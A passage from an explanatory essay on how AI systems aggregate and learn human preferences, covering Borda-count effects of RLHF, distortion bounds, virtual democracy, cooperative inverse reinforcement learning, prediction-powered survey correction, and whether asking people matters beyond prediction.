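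So the impossibility comes from the lack of interpersonal comparisons. Echenique and colleagues make the same point when they argue for using response times to supply the missing comparisons. A town without such comparisons can still vote, but it has to give up one of Arrow's conditions, which in practice is usually the third.

### What companies compute when they pool comparisons

When companies train chatbots on human feedback, they typically show people two answers, record which one each person prefers, and fit a single reward function to everyone's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, whether or not the company intended this.

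An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the other options. The reason it appears is fairly simple. The fitting procedure adjusts the score of each option *a* until

Σ predicted share of wins for *a* against *b* = Σ actual share of wins for *a* against *b*

where both sums run over all the other options *b*. The left-hand side goes up with the score of *a*, so the options that win most often overall get the highest scores. (This assumes that every pair comes up equally often.)

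Suppose 60 people rank a park first, a road second and a car park last, while 40 rank the road first, the car park second and the park last. The park wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. The road wins 40% against the park and 100% against the car park, an average of 70%. The reward function therefore scores the road highest, even though most people prefer the park to both alternatives. If the comparisons had left out the car park, the park would have scored highest.

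The 60 park supporters could also win by pretending to prefer the car park to the road, which would cut the road's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback have an incentive to do this. People who know a machine is learning from their behaviour have a similar incentive to act as if their preferences were different.

The Borda count can also fail to reflect how much people gain or lose. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions, and most of its customers are well off. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% of students who need it, and reading it wastes time worth 1 to each of the other 80%. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 −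 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons.

If people always choose what they prefer, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always rank the options by average benefit, however much data it has. Pooling does give the right order when people's disagreements are only random variation of the same kind for every option. Giving less weight to extreme preferences also has an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

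### How much welfare can this lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad the results can get. They define a method's distortion as

best possible average welfare / average welfare the method achieves

in the worst case, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the welfare they might have had. The calculation assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β, so it takes the interpersonal comparisons for granted. Even then, if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

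(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | How often people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent. People who sometimes make mistakes make fewer of them when more is at stake, so their mistakes contain information about how much they care. If they always picked the better option, we couldn't tell from their choices whether they thought it was slightly or vastly better.

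The worst case involves a small group with a great deal to gain. Suppose β is 5 and one treatment out of many is worth 1 to about 2.5% of patients and nothing to the rest. Every other treatment is worth nothing to those patients and 0.01 to everyone else. The small group nearly always chooses its treatment, while the other patients choose almost at random. Overall, each treatment wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so no one could tell from the data that the small group's treatment does about two and a half times as much good on average as any other.

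Standard training on human feedback can do worse than this limit. Without a restriction on how far the model can move from its original behaviour, the distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With the usual restriction, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. A method called Nash learning does as well as any method can. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

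These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. With Nash learning, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28, so the best single policy for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. The paper's method reduced this to 1.08 by using information about each person to serve different people different coffees. It guarantees every group on a list drawn up in advance what Nash learning guarantees the whole population, even if the groups overlap.

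This works well for choosing drinks, and for much of what a chatbot does. If Ana likes tea and Ben likes coffee, nobody needs to know which of them cares more. But the town can't build a park for Ana and a road for Ben on the same strip of land. The method also does no better in the worst case if the groups are unrelated to what their members want.

### Can a machine learn the rule by watching?

People have been settling conflicts between interests for thousands of years, so a machine might learn how to do it from their decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of American health officials who had to decide during the Covid-19 pandemic whether to close schools. Closing them protected vulnerable people but harmed students and parents, and the officials' decisions may reveal how they weighed these groups' interests against each other.

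The method assumes that the decider ranks policies by a weighted power mean,

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + …)^(1/p)

where uᵢ is the policy's value to person *i*, wᵢ is that person's weight, and *p* says how the decider feels about inequality. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As *p* approaches 0, it ranks policies by a weighted product, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person matters.

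Suppose an official gives two people equal weight and prefers a policy worth 2 to each of them over one worth 4 to one and 1 to the other. The product is 4 in both cases, so the official must favor the worse-off person more than the product rule does, and *p* is below 0. If the same official would choose 6 and 1 over 2 and 2, then *p* is between about −0.5 and 0.

Pardeshi and colleagues proved that if the weights are known, the number of decisions a machine needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the machine must learn the weights too, that number grows slightly faster than the population. They tested their algorithm on invented deciders, whose *p* and weights they had chosen, and it recovered these more accurately with more decisions and less noise. They warn that the algorithm could require too much computation for a whole country.

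The machine must also be given each policy's value to each person before it starts, so it needs the interpersonal comparisons it was supposed to help with. Suppose *p* is 1 and somebody has doubled all of Ben's numbers by mistake. The machine will infer half the true weight that the official gives Ben relative to everyone else, and it will still predict the official's decisions perfectly. It can therefore imitate the official but can't determine whether the official neglects Ben or Ben's numbers are too high.

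Even a correct answer would describe only what the official cares about. If a council has always put its parks in neighbourhoods where people vote, the AI will learn to give less weight to people who don't vote, even in towns the council has never seen. Pardeshi and colleagues present the method as a way to understand decision-makers or to imitate successful ones, but somebody has to judge which ones were successful. Learning from many institutions would dilute any one council's prejudices, but institutions follow different rules for different purposes. An emergency ward in a disaster tries to save as many lives as it can, while disability law requires expensive changes to buildings to help a few people. Observing both doesn't show which rule an AI should follow when it allocates something new.

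### Letting models of people vote

Designers could build a model of each person's preferences and count its predictions as that person's votes, instead of looking for the right rule. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes this approach, known as virtual democracy, and lists its uses in self-driving cars, food donation and kidney exchange.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built the largest example from about 18 million answers about self-driving cars, given by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to 23 features, such as the number of people at risk and whether they were crossing legally. They then averaged everybody's weights into one model, because a car about to crash has no time to consult a separate model for each person. Under the kind of model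 they used, all the common voting rules pick the same winner, so they didn't need to choose between them.

The averaged model chose the same option as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the result, but this agreement doesn't measure whether the individual models were accurate. Many probably weren't, because there were only about 14 answers per person. In a simulation with 20 voters, the models needed 30 answers each to pick the right winner 84% of the time.

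Averaging also brings back the problem with Ana and Ben. The method assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so people who answer consistently get larger weights and pull the average further towards their views. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) addresses a different fairness problem and proposes letting the individual models vote on each decision. Under majority voting, a group that makes up a fifth of the voters and always agrees could lose every time, so the paper looks for voting rules that let the group get its way in about a fifth of the decisions.

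The choice of voting rule also affects how much the result changes when models predict people's votes wrongly. Anson Kahng and colleagues showed in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) that the Borda count is robust to such errors. It adds up many comparisons, so mistakes tend to cancel out. Rules that always follow the majority in head-to-head contests are more fragile, because a few wrong predictions can reverse a close result. The Borda count is therefore a sensible choice when designers have to rely on imperfect models, even though it causes trouble when companies use it by accident to pool comparisons.

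Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used virtual democracy for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that hand it out. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Many answered as many as 100 questions. Noothigattu and colleagues report that the models built from these answers predicted such comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. When a donation comes in, the models rank hundreds of possible recipients and the system combines their rankings. The weight each group gets in the system also came from asking participants how much say each group should have.

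None of these systems consults anyone when it makes a decision, but each began with people's answers to questions. Observing people would have been a poor substitute, because hardly anyone has ever had to choose which pedestrians a car should hit, and a volunteer's deliveries don't show where the volunteer thinks the food should go if the charity chooses the destinations.

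## What does asking people add?

The designers of the food charity's system could have had two reasons for asking people so many questions. Asking can give a machine information that is harder or impossible to get by watching. Asking might also matter in itself. Most people think a surgeon should ask before operating, even if the surgeon is sure what the patient will say. The first reason gets weaker as machines get better at predicting answers, but the second may not.

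### Teaching a machine that is watching

Standard IRL assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that acting that way is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches won't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has stood on the hotplate too long.

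"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward. That reward depends on the situation, on what each of them does, and on a number θ that represents what the person cares about. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts with probabilities for its possible values. Because they share a reward, the robot does better by learning θ and the person does better by teaching the robot about it.

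In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to a woman and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items |
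|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

If nobody were watching, she should make two staples. But if she does that in front of a robot that expects her to act as if unobserved, it will infer only that θ is below 0.5 and make only staples. Making one of each instead loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In general, making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

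Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, with 500 different reward functions. A demonstrator who acted as if unobserved went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A demonstrator who was trying to teach also visited the other good spot, and the robot learned much more.

The theory assumes that the woman knows θ, and that she and the robot each understand how the other will act. It was also hard to apply, because for years researchers could only solve games with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. The assistant reduced a simulated builder's actions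 from 200 to 158 and increased the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The players didn't have to describe the house. When the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks. This supports inferring what people want from their actions as much as it supports direct input, although the player was there to correct every mistake.

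### Questions that separate two explanations

Asking a question can sometimes reveal a preference that no amount of watching could. Under the shaped reward described earlier, the writer gets nothing from working but loves sitting down to work. This reward predicts the same behaviour as the true one as long as the surroundings don't change. Suppose the machine asks whether the writer would rather spend the next hour already at the desk and staying there, or on the sofa and about to move to the desk. The first hour is worth 1 and the second 0 under the true reward, but they are worth 0 and 9 under the shaped reward. Both hours end at the desk, so what follows is the same, and the writer's answer shows which reward is right. The writer's behaviour can't reveal this preference, because the writer can only choose what to do from where they already are.

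But the machine has to ask the right questions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare kinds of data by working out which reward functions would produce the same data. They show that people's comparisons can leave the reward uncertain even if the machine collects infinitely many. For example, if it only asks about pairs of futures that begin in the same place, shaping adds the same amount to both, so the writer's answers fit both the original reward and the shaped one.

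Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had robots find the gaps in what people had taught them. Suppose a user shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully avoiding the laptop but paying little attention to the mug's distance from people. The robot detects this from the demonstrations, so it keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it seemed to have learned about people. It then offers the user two paths that differ in how close they come to a person. In simulations with few questions, this method beat the standard one by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, robots learned more when they chose questions this way, and also when they told users what to focus on.

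Questions take up people's time, so a machine also needs a rule for when to stop asking. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) derives one, under which a robot asks only while the expected value of another answer outweighs the burden of asking for it. Robbie's question to Harriet about the hotel room was worth 8, so Robbie should ask unless she would lose more than that by being interrupted.

Answering a question is also behaviour, so the machine still needs an assumption about how answers relate to what people want. Suppose two explanations start out equally likely and the machine assumes that people answer correctly nine times out of ten. One answer raises its confidence in an explanation to 90%, and a second that agrees raises it to almost 99%. If the person is lying or mistaken about themselves, the machine becomes just as confident in the wrong explanation. Merker and colleagues' robot assumes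 that users told to focus on distance ignore everything else, so a user who rejects a path because it tilts the mug will mislead it.

A machine that asks people what they value has to assume that they are honest and know themselves, instead of assuming a particular link between their values and their actions. Assuming honesty and self-knowledge is often safer. For example, a patient usually has little reason to lie about where it hurts, and a doctor who had to work it out from the patient's walk would make more mistakes.

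### Correcting a model with a few hundred answers

A machine that wants to know what a population thinks doesn't have to ask everyone. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's predictions for many people with real answers from a few:

corrected estimate = average prediction for everyone − (average prediction for the people asked − their average answer)

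Suppose a model predicts 62% support for a new tram line across 10,000 simulated people. Researchers then ask 500 real people. The model predicted that 60% of them would support the line, but 54% do, so its prediction was 6 points too high. Subtracting that error from the original prediction gives a corrected estimate of 62 − 6 = 56%.

The survey alone gives 54%. The correction raises this figure because the model predicted that the 500 would be slightly less keen than the population as a whole. A useless model does not distort the average. If it predicted 90% for everyone, the formula would give 90 − (90 − 54) = 54%, the survey result.

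The number of people to ask depends on the precision the researchers want and on how much the model's errors vary:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / number asked + variance of its predictions / number simulated)

With enough simulated people, the second term hardly matters. An error of 30 points does no harm if it is the same for everyone, because the correction removes it. The trouble comes from errors that differ from person to person. For a question on which people are evenly split, the researchers would need to ask about this many people for a margin of 3 points:

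| Share of the variation in answers that the model explains | People to ask |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,067 |
| 10% | 960 |
| 40% | 640 |
| 90% | 107 |

These numbers are about the same for a city and a large country. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, and so, nearly always, does reporting separately on four equally large groups. A model that explained all the variation would need no correction, but researchers could only confirm that it did by asking people.

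Current models are near the top of the table. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied the method to 83 outcomes from two large American surveys. For averages, adding predictions from conventional statistical models made the estimates as precise as those from a survey 7 to 12% larger. Predictions from language models improved precision less. At best, then, about 900 interviews combined with predictions could match the precision of 1,000 interviews alone.

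Real answers can also make the model more accurate. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how many randomly chosen people you would need to poll to match a model's accuracy. On questions from a weekly American poll, the strongest model was as accurate as a sample of about 31 people. Adding twelve other models raised that number by 1.5. Showing the strongest model the real results of three other questions from the same poll raised the number by 7, and showing it the results of half the poll raised the number by 19.

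The other models added so little because they make the same mistakes as the best one. On older surveys, when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking with people.

Researchers also have to decide how many people to ask each question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a survey about paying $4 more for an oat-milk latte and banning gas stoves. A model might predict well who would pay for the latte but give misleading answers about stoves, so it would make sense to ask more people about stoves. But the researchers don't know which question the model is bad at before anyone has answered.

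### What can go wrong with the answers?

All these corrections assume that the people who answer represent the people who don't. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* reports that 92% of invited panel members completed an August 2026 survey. But only 12% of people had responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

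A low response rate doesn't by itself make a survey inaccurate. The error in an unadjusted average is the share of people who don't answer multiplied by the difference between them and those who do. At a 3% response rate, if 54% of respondents support the tram and 52% of everyone else does, the error is 0.97 × 2, or about 2 points. If only 34% of everyone else does, the error is about 19 points. Pew reduces this error by weighting its respondents to match the population on age, education, religion, past votes and volunteering. Weighting can't correct for any remaining differences between people who answer pollsters' letters and otherwise similar people who throw them away.

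Online surveys that anyone can join are cheaper but attract people who click through for the money and, more recently, bots. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* estimates that someone with five automated accounts could earn $30,000 a month from such surveys. Someone cheating on Pew's own panel, which people can't sign up for, would earn about $22.

Honest respondents may describe themselves in ways that don't match their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) used a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers and then rated 29,347 answers. People who cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. But they didn't favour answers that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text. Their stated priorities revealed little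 about the concrete features they rewarded, such as length.

People can also use the same word for different things. In 1,500 written responses from the same dataset, which covers 75 countries, 49% asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else. Some meant that AI should cite sources, some that it should give expert opinion, and some that it should be willing to state unpopular views. A designer who assumed that the 49% all wanted the same kind of AI would disappoint many of them. Clicks would have been no clearer, though. The disagreement was visible because people could explain what they meant.

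*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI more accurately through choices than through written instructions. Many didn't realise which method worked better for them and chose the less accurate AI agent to make decisions for them. Making choices in order to teach an AI is still direct input, so this result favours one way of asking people over another.

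People also sometimes lie when asked what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result of one existing method for learning from people who disagree almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

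### Would a perfect predictor still need to ask?

If a machine could predict everybody's answers perfectly, none of these faults would matter, because it would never need to ask for information. The only reason left to ask would be whatever value asking has in itself.

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) argues that asking people adds a good deal that simulating them would not. The paper reviews 16 proposals for replacing human participants in research and AI development with AI. Most were meant to save time, half to cut costs, and six to protect people from harm, for instance in experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal. Some of the paper's objections are practical, and better models might overcome them. For example, a model trained before 2018 would have missed the change in social media users' worries about privacy that year. The deeper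 objection is that real participants can withhold data, opt out, complain or report wrongdoing. Simulated participants can't do any of this for them, so replacing people shifts power to the developers.

Consent is the clearest case of what asking adds. If a machine correctly predicts that Ana would agree to marry Ben, they are still not married, because Ana has to give her consent herself. But few people mind if a neighbour who knows they would say yes borrows their ladder without asking, and paramedics treat unconscious patients without waiting for permission. Predicted consent seems to be good enough when little is at stake or when nobody can ask the person, but it doesn't justify operating on someone who is awake.

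The case for a right to contest decisions depends more on the possibility that the AI makes mistakes. If it wrongly concludes that Lina is happy at home and stops offering her training courses, she needs to be able to find out and object. A perfect predictor wouldn't make that mistake, but Lina couldn't know it was perfect unless somebody kept comparing its predictions with what people said. She would therefore still have good reason to want the right to object.

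*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes, because its designers must be able to justify its behaviour to people with different beliefs about value. On this view, the process helps to make the decision right. If two people toss a coin for the last concert ticket, the winner should have it because the toss was fair, not because it revealed who deserved the ticket.

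Suppose two towns each get a park. One holds a vote, which the park wins by 55% to 45%. In the other, a machine perfectly predicts the same result, and the council builds the park without a vote. Ben wanted a road instead. He still had some influence in the second town, because if enough of his neighbours had also wanted the road, the machine would have predicted that and the town would have built it.

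When an AI predicts a vote instead of holding it, Ben loses the ability to check the result. Anyone can recount ballots, but checking a prediction requires holding the vote. Ben also loses control over what happens next, since whoever runs the AI decides which votes it predicts and whether to act on the results. The case for asking people is therefore strong for decisions that affect who holds power, including decisions about the AI's own rules, and weak for decisions such as which film to recommend.

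Merely collecting people's opinions doesn't make a decision legitimate either. According to the research group MINT's summary of their 2025 article, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing and training on human feedback give AI no political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree morally. A company can pay a few thousand people to rate answers without giving the people its product affects any say in the rules.

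Political campaigns already face a choice between simulating voters and asking them. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Claudio Novelli accepts simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether a party should enter an alliance. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns, worries about politicians who use AI to learn what the public thinks and then repeat it to the public. People partly take their opinions from politicians, so repeating a wrong prediction could make it true.

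### People who stay silent

Asking has its own problem, because it counts only the people who answer. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults votes on ending its evening bus service. Only 200 vote, and 60% of them want to end it, so the service ends. The other 800 are mostly working or looking after children, and only 30% of them would end it. Support for ending it in the whole town is therefore only 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36%. A model that overestimated the non-voters' support by ten points would put the total at 44%, which is still too low to end the service.

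In this town, even a rather bad model serves the silent majority better than a properly run vote. Some people stay silent on purpose and may not want a machine to speak for them, so Agnew and colleagues' concern for the right to opt out is a reason for caution, though it doesn't help the shift worker who needs the bus.

The town could also send someone to survey people at the bus stop. A few dozen answers from non-voters would show whether the model was roughly right about them, and Bang and colleagues' results suggest that some people's answers improve predictions about others. On its own, their strongest model predicted the views of American demographic and political groups as accurately as a sample of 27 group members would have. When it was also given the poll's overall result, it matched a sample of 163.

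However, those groups consisted of people who answer polls. On older surveys, including some from Africa and Latin America, whose respondents are less well represented online, even the best model provided only as much information as surveying 13 to 17 people. Bang and colleagues recommend reserving human interviews for underrepresented groups like these.

### What people do when they know they are watched

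A person who answers a question can decide what to leave out. She can tell her doctor that she drinks too much without telling her employer. A machine that has access to her shopping, messages and location can infer that she drinks too much whether or not she wants it to. Keeping her own data private helps only partly, because the machine can make a good guess using data shared by people like her. More accurate predictions strengthen the argument for letting a machine infer what people want, but they also reduce how much people can keep to themselves.

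Surveys also intrude on people's privacy, but researchers can estimate what a population thinks from several hundred or a few thousand answers, which they can store without names. An AI needs much more information to serve each person individually, however it collects it.

People who know that a machine is learning from them also behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to exaggerate to help the machine learn, like the woman with the paperclips. Others will hide things. A driver whose insurer records every journey may brake gently until the trial period ends, and someone thinking about divorce may stop searching for lawyers. Suppose 10% of married people want information about divorce, but half of them avoid looking for it because they know a machine is watching. The machine will estimate 5%, and watching more couples won't correct the error.

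It could avoid this by watching in secret, but then nobody has consented, and people will change their behaviour once they find out. An anonymous survey might get closer to 10% if people believe it is anonymous. They are less likely to believe that if they have already caught the same company watching them.
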